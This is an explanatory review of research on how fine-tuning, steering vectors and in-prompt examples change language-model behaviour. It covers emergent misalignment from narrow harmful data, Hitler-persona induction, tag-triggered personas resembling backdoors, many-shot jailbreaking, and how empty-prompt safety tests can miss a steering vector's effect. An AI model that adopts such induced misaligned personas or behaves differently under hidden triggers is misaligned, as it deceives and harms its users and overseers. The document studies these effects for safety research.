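The shop's owner might want the assistant to be formal about deliveries and chatty about everything else. If every training example is about a delivery, the model could learn to be formal only about deliveries or to be formal in general, because both fit the examples. For a rank-one update to make the model formal in general, $a \cdot h$ only has to be steady across topics, but to make it formal only about deliveries, $a \cdot h$ must be large for deliveries and near zero for other topics.

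Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, misbehaves broadly. They found a direction for the general behavior and used it to control misalignment. A narrow direction, which confines the bad behavior to the topic of the training data, also exists, but the model learned it only when they added a KL divergence loss, which penalizes changes to its output probabilities.

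Of the two directions, the general one achieved a lower loss, held up better when perturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in its original training. Training favors the general direction because it is more efficient and stable and uses something the model already relies on. This helps explain why narrow fine-tuning so often resembles steering. When moving along an existing direction is enough to reduce the loss, training does little to teach the model when to do so.

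Soligo and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge to the same general direction, but this seems to be true only of similar datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from models trained on data in different formats. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. When they rewrote the medical advice as code, keeping the content the same, its direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

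The directions are also not interchangeable. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil the further the question was from the training data, as measured in the original model's activations. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is evidence against training having switched on the same trait everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a constant vector, since later layers can respond to the same vector differently depending on the question, as the trigger task showed.

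Other results are mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the shifts on training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment and warns that superficial features of the data can mislead. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers.

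### New facts and skills

Fine-tuning is most likely to amount to adding a steering vector when it is narrow and trains the model toward something it already represents, such as caution, sycophancy or a known city under a codename. The shop's formal register is probably another example. But a fine-tuned model can contain a constant shift and also have learned things that the shift does not explain.

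In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such shifts in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding a scaled-up version of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text like its training data. Steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about a cake baking method. From such clues, an AI agent could identify the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them.

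The shift helps the model predict its training documents. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along this direction with those of the original model, three models trained on false facts all became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text. They conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent one subject all the time because every training document is about it.

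They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. With two web texts for every document about the false facts, steering with the shift had little more effect than no steering. Yet Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B still retained most of the false facts, while Llama 3.2 1B lost more of them. So, at least in the first two models, the facts did not depend on the constant shift. The shift represents the topic of baking, and the weights must store the false oven temperature in some other way.

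The size of a vector also limits how many facts it can hold. A vector of 4096 16-bit numbers contains 65,536 bits, while the prices of 10,000 products, if each is an unrelated three-digit number, take almost 100,000 bits. No fixed vector of that size could give the shop's assistant its whole price list, however the later layers used it. A LoRA update of rank 8 to a single matrix contains 16 times as many numbers, which is at least enough room for the list. The limit doesn't rule out adding a few new facts to a vector, but Wang's successes all involved cities, functions and attitudes that the model already knew.

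The evidence is harder to interpret for skills. Fixed vectors came close to full fine-tuning on many of Adila's tasks, but a model's test accuracy can rise because it has learned to do the task or because it has learned to use an ability it already had, for instance by giving its answer in the right format. The 12-point gap on list operations in Qwen 3 4B suggests that a fixed vector can't reproduce everything training adds there. Broad chat training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, also seems to differ from narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of a constant shift after chat training, and they caution against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for models trained on varied data.

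## Fitted models of behavior: examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

If a steering vector and a set of examples can both make the shop's assistant formal, the owner might ask how many examples would have the same effect as the vector. Researchers can answer this without looking inside the model. They vary the number of examples and the strength of steering, measure how often the behavior appears, and fit a formula to the results. The best-known formula comes from probability theory. It treats the examples as evidence and the steering vector as a change in the model's prior, the probabilities it starts with before any examples.

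### Examples as evidence for a concept

A web page usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts its next word well has to work out what kind of page it is reading. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls the kind of page a latent concept and argues that in-context learning is the same process applied to a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the model infers that the text resembles a short biography, where a nationality often follows a name, and continues with "Polish". The model infers the concept from the examples, but it must already have learned where Curie was born during training.

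In this account, the model's prediction is an average over all concepts $c$, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\; p(c \mid x)$$

Bayes' rule supplies the weights. To compare a concept $c$ with an alternative $c'$, multiply their prior odds by how much better $c$ explains the prompt. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 1 to 400 that it is writing as a formal shopkeeper, and each formal answer in the prompt is four times as likely to come from a formal shopkeeper as from anyone else. After four examples the odds are 256 to 400, a probability of 39%. After five they are 1,024 to 400, or 72%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

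$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the concept, and each example adds the same amount to it. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising quickly, then leveling off.

Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the right concept outweighs its rivals. If each example favors it over a rival by 0.5 in log-odds, ten examples shrink the rival's relative weight by a factor of about 150. The proof assumes that the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random text generators), that the language model has learned this mixture exactly, and that the right concept is in it. Prompts also differ from the training text, since "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in a real biography. The proof therefore requires the examples to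 provide more information about the concept than is lost through this mismatch.

To test the theory, they trained small models on artificial text of this kind. Both transformers and recurrent networks learned from examples in their prompts, and the hidden concepts in the training text were crucial to this. But larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training text no better. A theory about the training text alone cannot explain this difference.

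### Adding steering to the sum

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to personas and extends it to steering. The concept $c$ is now a target persona, and $c'$ is any behavior that does not fit it. An ideal Bayesian would add the same amount of evidence for every matching example. In earlier experiments, language models gained less from each additional example, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence from $N$ examples grow as $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$.

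For steering, they assume that each concept has its own direction $d$ in the activations, nearly at right angles to the others, and that the log-odds of the concept depend linearly on how far the activation lies along $d$. Adding $m \cdot d$ then raises the log-odds by $m\lVert d\rVert^2$ whatever the prompt. They interpret this constant shift as a change in the prior. The full formula is

$$\log o(c \mid x) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

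where $o(c \mid x)$ is the odds of the persona, $m$ is the steering strength and $b$ is the prior log-odds. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ convert steering and examples into the same units. Even odds mean log-odds of zero, so the number of examples needed to reach them is

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If the prior is −6 and $N$ examples add evidence of $1.5\sqrt{N}$, so that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the persona reaches even odds without steering when $1.5\sqrt{N} = 6$, at 16 examples. Steering that adds 3 lowers the evidence needed to 3, which takes 4 examples.

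| Examples | Log-odds, unsteered | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | 1.5 | 82% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 3 | 95% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 6 | 99.8% |

The same vector raises the probability by under 5 points with no examples and by 64 points with nine. A safety test that steers the model on an empty prompt could therefore miss most of the vector's effect. The formula could also explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior and the model suddenly starts to imitate them.

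The formula gives later examples less weight, so it matters whether steering changes the prior or acts like extra evidence. It would make no difference for an ideal Bayesian, who adds both to the same log-odds. On an empty prompt, steering worth +3 has the same effect as four examples. If it acted like four extra examples on every prompt, the model would reach even odds after another 12. The formula treats steering as a change of prior, so the model reaches even odds after 4 examples.

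### The fit on five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using datasets for five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset has 1,000 statements, and the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it would say each one. The persona's answer is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that merely says "yes" more often does not score as having the persona. The researchers put 0 to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt while steering one layer with a difference-in-means vector at many strengths, both toward and away from the persona.

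For every combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. This gave 725 averages per persona, to which they fitted the four constants. They then repeated the fit with two or three neighboring steering strengths left out and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover points $N^*$ was 0.97.

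The results for other models were similar. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, though Qwen's crossover points were less predictable, at 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B also reached 0.98, but it took up the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science.

These correlations are high partly because the task is easy. Behavior rises from near 0 to near 1 as either quantity increases, with long plateaus, so many S-shaped formulas would correlate well with the data. Most of the missing steering strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit. The additive structure is still informative, because one set of constants has to describe every combination of examples and steering. But a correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out other formulas, including the one in which steering acts like extra examples.

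The same formula fits a task without personas. In flipped-label sentiment analysis, the model classifies sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples consistently use the wrong labels. The steering vector is the difference between activations with flipped and normal labels. The task took many more examples with Llama than the personas did, but the correlation was 0.96.

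This result means the formula applies more widely, but it makes the theory behind the formula less specific. Selecting a known concept does not easily explain reversed labels, unless we assume that the model already had the swapped rule among its concepts, with a very low prior. The formula would then fit both selecting a known concept and learning a new rule, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

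### Where the formula breaks down

According to the formula, stronger steering always brings the persona's probability closer to 100%. In Llama 3.1 8B, this held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond a point that differed between personas, the probability moved toward 50%, the level of random guessing, even with very long prompts. The vector had presumably pushed the activations so far from their normal range that the model could no longer use the examples.

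Steering also worked only in one or a few layers, and in Phi-4-mini it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas nonlinearly or not at all, or that their vector was poor. The formula can fit this case with $a = 0$, but then it explains nothing about steering.

The assumption that concepts have separate directions is also only approximate. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked several emotions as a model read a story, and found that steering toward sadness also changed the model's belief in anger. A formula with one persona and one alternative cannot represent such side effects.

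### Fine-tuning as a third term

If examples and steering add up on one scale, fine-tuning may belong on it too. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, propose

$$\log o(c \mid \text{data}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{examples}}$$

A model fine-tuned on harmless facts about a historical figure, none of which identifies the figure on its own, can adopt that person's character and values on unrelated subjects. This result led Berczi and colleagues to ask whether the same facts would have the same effect in a prompt.

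They used questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favorite music, written in the first person. After about six of them, Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time when asked about its name, parents and birth, and after 15 it almost always did. Another model graded its answers to five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and the score fell from about 92 to 53 on a 100-point scale of alignment. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with the persona, the score fell from 91 to 74. The share of identity questions answered as Hitler rose in an S-shaped curve as examples were added, and Bigelow's formula fitted the curve well. In a follow-up with nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that models needed 3 to 10 facts to answer as the persona half the time. Harmless personas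 caused almost no misalignment.

Berczi and colleagues then tried to reverse the change. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts and filled its prompt with contrary examples, such as "As an AI, I don't have a physical form". After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time without these examples, and adding them recovered 68% of its lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time without the examples, and adding them recovered only 14%.

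They describe the persona as harder to reverse after longer training. The additive formula predicts this even if the model does not come to hold the persona in a different way. A probability of 71% is 0.9 in log-odds, and 99% is 4.6. If the contrary examples subtract 3 from the log-odds in both cases, 71% falls to 11%, but 99% falls only to 83%. These probabilities concern identity, while the 68% and 14% concern alignment, so the calculation shows only that addition can produce a pattern like this. To check whether it does here, one would have to measure whether an example shifts the log-odds by the same amount after two passes as after five.

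Some results do not fit simple addition. After one or two passes of training, the first four to eight contrary examples made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format, which resembled the training data, took effect before the content of the answers did. That is plausible, and a Bayesian can count the format as evidence, but the formula would need another term for it.

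Tags add another complication. The researchers put the Hitler facts between a start tag and an end tag and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama then answered tagged questions as Hitler and mostly answered untagged ones as an assistant. When they tagged the assistant's answers instead, the pattern reversed. So the prompt had given the model something like two separate beliefs, one for each format.

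Fine-tuning with tags had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, which identified as Hitler in 60% of answers to tagged questions. Tagged contrary examples reduced this to 0%, while untagged ones raised it to 72%. Berczi and colleagues explain the rise by saying that evidence of normal behavior without the tag makes the tag more significant. The rise may be noise, because a gap of 12 points is less than two standard errors if each figure comes from 100 answers, as elsewhere in the study. Even without the rise, a single log-odds for the persona cannot describe this model, because the same evidence eliminates the persona when tagged but doesn't weaken it when untagged.

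Three datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had changed models' personas through fine-tuning but had essentially no effect in a prompt, even with 90 examples. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the shared scale. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these facts do not point to a coherent character that the model knows from its training. But then it is unclear what fine-tuning on them activates. Fine-tuning on old bird names, for instance, makes GPT-4.1 answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) proposed that the training text contains many speakers from that century but none who adopt its outlook only to name birds. If that is right, the broad concept of a nineteenth-century speaker exists, and a Bayesian model should be able to infer it from either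 prompting or fine-tuning.

Perhaps each bird name is very weak evidence, and fine-tuning has more effect because it goes over the list repeatedly. The number of prompt examples that match a given amount of training would then differ between datasets, and nobody could predict the effect of fine-tuning from a test with prompts. Berczi and colleagues planned to fit one formula to both prompting and fine-tuning but had not yet done so. The fine-tuning term is still a hypothesis, whereas hundreds of measurements support Bigelow's steering term.

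### Does the model have beliefs?

Bigelow and colleagues equate the model's belief in a persona with the probability that it gives the persona's answer. Under that definition, any behavior with a probability implies a "belief", so a good fit can't show that the belief exists separately from the behavior. They also fitted averages, which can hide what happens in a single run. If the model switched abruptly at a different point in each sequence of examples, the average over 100 sequences could still be a smooth S-curve.

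Better evidence would be one internal quantity that changes with the examples and accounts for many different answers. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found such a quantity in small transformers they had trained. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of one of several biased dice, and the model had to predict the next roll. Its activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per die, and the weights approximated the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the dice. In Bigelow's persona task, the corresponding weights in a language model also rose with the number of examples, much as a Bayesian probability would.

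With enough variety in training, the small transformers could also predict unfamiliar dice, but they did so using directions nearly at right angles to the vectors for the familiar dice. This resembles the earlier distinction between recognizing a task and learning a new mapping, and suggests that the Bayesian account, in which the model selects a known concept, covers only part of in-context learning.

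For personas, it also matters what the belief is about. When a reader tried some of the Hitler prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, the model sometimes remarked that someone seemed to be assembling a biography. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that inducing a persona through a prompt is "largely role-play". The model may infer that the user wants Hitler's answers without coming to treat Hitler's opinions as true. (The team has since developed *Personascope* to measure how deeply models adopt personas.)

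Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for the difference in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a classifier on these activations to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to claims that historical figures believed but that are now known to be false. Putting biographical facts in the prompt, following Berczi's procedure, changed what the model asserted but had little effect on how the classifier scored the claims. The log-odds in the formula may therefore represent a belief about which character should speak next, which is much weaker than believing what the character says.

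### Results that would refute the account

A Bayesian who knows that the examples are independent ignores their order, but language models don't. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related requirement. Suppose a model has read the results of 50 patients and gives the next one a 60% chance of recovery. If it first invents results for ten more patients and then predicts, its prediction should still average 60% over many attempts, because invented results provide no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed such tests over short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

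Others treat this as a matter of degree. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, calculate how much accuracy a model loses by relying on one order of the examples instead of averaging over many. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) likewise defines a "Bayes gap" between a trained model and the ideal predictor. Bigelow's formula describes averages over random sequences, so it is compatible with this weaker view, and its good fit is not evidence against Falck's objection.

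The claim that everything adds up in log-odds is easier to test, because Bayes' rule gives the prior log-odds a weight of 1 in the sum. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured that weight by showing models answers from an outside source, such as a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). On arithmetic, the models' own prior log-odds had a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a prior of −6 would shrink to −2.4, raising the probability from 0.2% to 8% before the outside answer adds any evidence. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when it came from outside, which is hard to reconcile with one belief behind both responses.

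Kawada and Kellis did not study personas or steering, so their result does not directly refute Bigelow's formula, but it suggests a test. If examples reduce the weight of the prior, and steering acts on the prior, then steering that adds 3 to the log-odds on an empty prompt should add less once the prompt contains examples. Under Bigelow's formula, it would still add 3. The comparison has to be in log-odds because changes in log-odds barely affect probabilities near 0% and 100%.

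Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, come closest to a direct test. They point out that two beliefs can give the same answer now but respond differently to new evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about a coin will give heads a probability of 50% after one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%. In their terms, a belief's content is its current answer, and its weight is the number of new observations it is worth.

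Li and colleagues gave nine models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary with the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence, so the weight should be 64 in each case. It ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. When the models first wrote the counts into the context while reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 for either form. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer without the evidence for it, and work out the weight again from the text when they need it.

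Unlike examples in a prompt, a steering vector adds no text that the model can reread. Li and colleagues used one to give models the answer that a list of tosses would have produced. In both 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses undid the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. In a 27-billion-parameter model that partly replaces attention with a recurrent state, the effect persisted. So in at least some models, steering can reproduce the answer that examples give, but not that answer's resistance to new evidence.

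Bigelow's formula partly allows for this. In the worked example, 16 examples alone and 4 examples with steering both give a probability of 50%. Nine more examples raise it to 82% in the first case and 92% in the second, because the formula discounts later examples more heavily. An ideal Bayesian choosing between the same two concepts would respond equally in both cases. The formula's prediction that steered behavior changes more easily therefore depends on the discount, which Bigelow and colleagues took from observed learning curves. They tested the formula only with examples that favored the persona. Giving the model contrary examples after steering would show whether the prediction also holds for evidence against the persona.

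## Data-matched experiments: the same information in the prompt or in the weights

Suppose the shop's product list contains the sentence "The Marlow is our only lamp with a brass base." The owner can paste the list into the assistant's prompt or fine-tune the assistant on it. One customer then asks what is special about the Marlow, and another asks which lamp has a brass base. If putting text in a prompt had the same effect as ordinary gradient descent on that text, the two assistants would do equally well on both questions. The comparison is fair only if both assistants start from the same model and receive the same information, and many early comparisons did not meet these conditions.

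### An older dispute over unequal models

Studies by Si and colleagues and by Awadalla and colleagues reported that prompted models handle unfamiliar data better than fine-tuned ones. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) objected that such studies mostly compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones. Si and colleagues, for example, compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, although GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters. Comparisons that favored fine-tuning could also be uneven. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) compared a fine-tuned T0 with a prompted GPT-3.

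Mosbach and colleagues used seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, either in the prompt or as training data. They then tested it on pairs that share their words but can differ in meaning, such as "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge". At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 points higher than prompting the same model, and at 30 billion the two were about equal. But the prompted 30-billion model beat the fine-tuned 125-million model by 7 to 11 points, so a comparison of unequal models would have reached the opposite conclusion. (The paper also concludes that fine-tuning wins at 30 billion parameters. This seems to depend on picking the stage of each training run that did best on the unfamiliar pairs.)

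In this task the model only has to answer yes or no about sentences it already largely understands. The two methods differ much more when the model has to learn new facts.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 of the facts, and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on new questions.

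| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model could identify what Daphne Barrington had directed. But when given the description, it assigned her name no higher probability than a random name from the data. Adding other facts in both orders did not help, nor did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000. GPT-4 could easily reverse the fact when it was in the prompt.

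Swapping the two halves of a true sentence can make it false. "Rex is a dog" does not imply that every dog is Rex, so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts only questions that the original fact answers. The celebrity data meet this condition because each description fits only one person.

Next-token training explains much of the failure. The sentence about Barrington trains the model to produce the film title after her name, but not her name after the title. A good predictor might still learn to expect the reversed statement, since people often state a fact in both orders, but the models did not.

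In another test, Berglund and colleagues trained a soft prompt for Llama 7B instead of changing its weights. The model still could not reverse the facts, which suggests the problem is how the model acquires the facts rather than where it stores them.

### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt. For each test question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers, without showing it the options.

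The first experiment used Berglund's celebrities. With all 3,600 training examples in the prompt, the model chose the right name almost every time, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%, roughly what the original model got. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favored names that had come at the end of training sentences, and those belonged to other celebrities. Its score therefore reflects this bias from training as well as a failure to learn the facts in reverse.

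The other datasets use made-up words, so that nothing the model learned earlier could help:

- Reversals: 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the same sentence with "more".
- Syllogisms: 69 pairs of premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model has to pick the valid conclusion, here "All troff are yomp", from six statements.
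- A hierarchy of 110 categories, copied from real animals and objects but with new words. If "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded, the model might read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony. The training set has 2,200 short articles.

In-context learning beat fine-tuning on the reversals again, but by less. The nonsense words seem to partly explain the smaller gap, because in-context learning also did much worse on Berglund's data once the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names. In-context learning did far better than fine-tuning on the syllogisms. Fine-tuning still beat chance, perhaps because a model could guess some valid conclusions from which words tend to appear together.

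On the hierarchy, prompting was better at reversals and syllogisms, but the fine-tuned model also got some reversals right. Related facts may have helped. A model that has read that eagles have wings can guess that eagles are birds, even if the training text only says that birds include eagles. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. Transformers trained from scratch on a similar hierarchy did fairly well on reversals when such clues were strong, and worse when the wrong options shared the same associations as the right one. So a fine-tuned model may get a reversal right without having inferred the reverse fact.

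In the hardest test, the training data gave only a category's parent, as in "gruds are abmes", and the model had to infer everything else about gruds. Prompting was barely better than fine-tuning on this test. The experiment may have put prompting at a disadvantage, because for the largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues placed only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt. They did this because the documents overlap and because long prompts worsened the model's performance. But if only one article mentions a category's parent, a random eighth of the documents will omit that article seven times in eight.

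The comparison has other limits. Multiple-choice scoring gives credit for weak associations and doesn't let the model reason before answering. Nearly all the results come from one model, released in 2024. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms, so the advantage of prompting depends on how well the model can use a long prompt.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found the same gap in a separate experiment on other models. It used 75 plausible but invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters mostly answered correctly when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly after being fine-tuned on it. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion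 parameters did poorly either way.

### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can reverse a fact in its prompt, it can write down the reversed fact, and the developer can train on that too. Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to generate additional fine-tuning data in two ways. They showed it one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. They also put the whole training set in the prompt and asked the model to infer what followed from one document combined with the rest.

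Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset did about as well as prompting on the celebrities and better on several other tests, even though all the added statements came from in-context learning. The model could take many steps to write those statements, but in the multiple-choice test it had to judge each answer at once. The fine-tuned model also did not have to search a long prompt at test time, and training may have made the nonsense words more familiar.

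Another model reversed the facts before fine-tuning, so the training data already contained the answer in the order the question required. The fine-tuned model has not learned to reverse facts in general. For the shop, this would mean adding "The only lamp with a brass base is the Marlow" to the training text. The owner has to guess which kinds of inference customers' questions will require.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues avoid this guess by retrieving the relevant document when a question arrives and putting it in the prompt. This almost solved the reversal task in their small transformers, but only when the training data included examples that showed a fact and its reverse in the same text. Without those examples, accuracy was only about 12%, even though the right document was always in the prompt.

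Park and colleagues had each model write questions about a news item and answer them with the item in its prompt. They then trained the model on the questions and answers without the item, which is a simple form of context distillation. In math and coding, the larger models became almost as accurate as they were with the news in their prompts. Training only on paraphrases of the news helped much less.

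Oddly, including the news item in front of each question and answer during training removed almost all of the benefit. The training loss explains why. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, and $z$ is that token's score before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Suppose the model gives "28" a probability of 0.05 without the definition and 0.98 with it. The push on the score is 0.95 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. When the model can already get the answer from the prompt, training changes the weights very little. This is one direct way the two kinds of learning compete. It also fits a result from Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the added inferences helped more when they split each document into separate sentences for training.

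### Fixing the curse without unifying the fact

Researchers have also tried to teach models to reverse facts by changing how they train on the original facts. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which was trained partly to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama.

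Such results could mean that the right training produces one memory of a fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using two kinds of gap-filling. BERT-style models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Left-to-right models can do something similar if each training text contains a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one direction.

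| Facts | Ordinary training | BERT-style | Left-to-right with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic facts, trained from scratch | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

In the last two rows, the BERT-style model was BERT-Large and the other was Gemma 3 4B, so the difference between those columns may come from the models. The first column reproduces the reversal curse in a newer model than Berglund or Lampinen used.

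When Coda-Forno and colleagues never blanked out the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. Gap-filling helps only if training sometimes requires the model to produce that entity, such as Barrington, from the rest of the sentence.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared activations inside the MLPs for a fact and its reverse, at the point where the model produces the answer, and found them far apart. A linear classifier also could not distinguish the change in activations from a fact to its reverse from the change to some other fact. For the left-to-right model, this was true even when the other fact was unrelated. They conclude that the model stores a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Some distance is expected because the model is about to produce a different name in each case, and a shared memory could exist at an earlier point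 or in a nonlinear form. But the results provide no evidence that learning a fact in one direction now gives the model the other direction.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary next-token training but added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They prove that adding these sentences is enough to break the reversal curse in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, where a single matrix turns the name in the question into scores for the possible answers.

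A simplified case shows the idea. Take one couple and leave out the words for the relation. The columns stand for Alice and Bob in the question, and the rows for Alice and Bob as answers. "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in the lower left, and the reversed question depends on $x$:

$$\text{fact only: } \begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{with identities: } \begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

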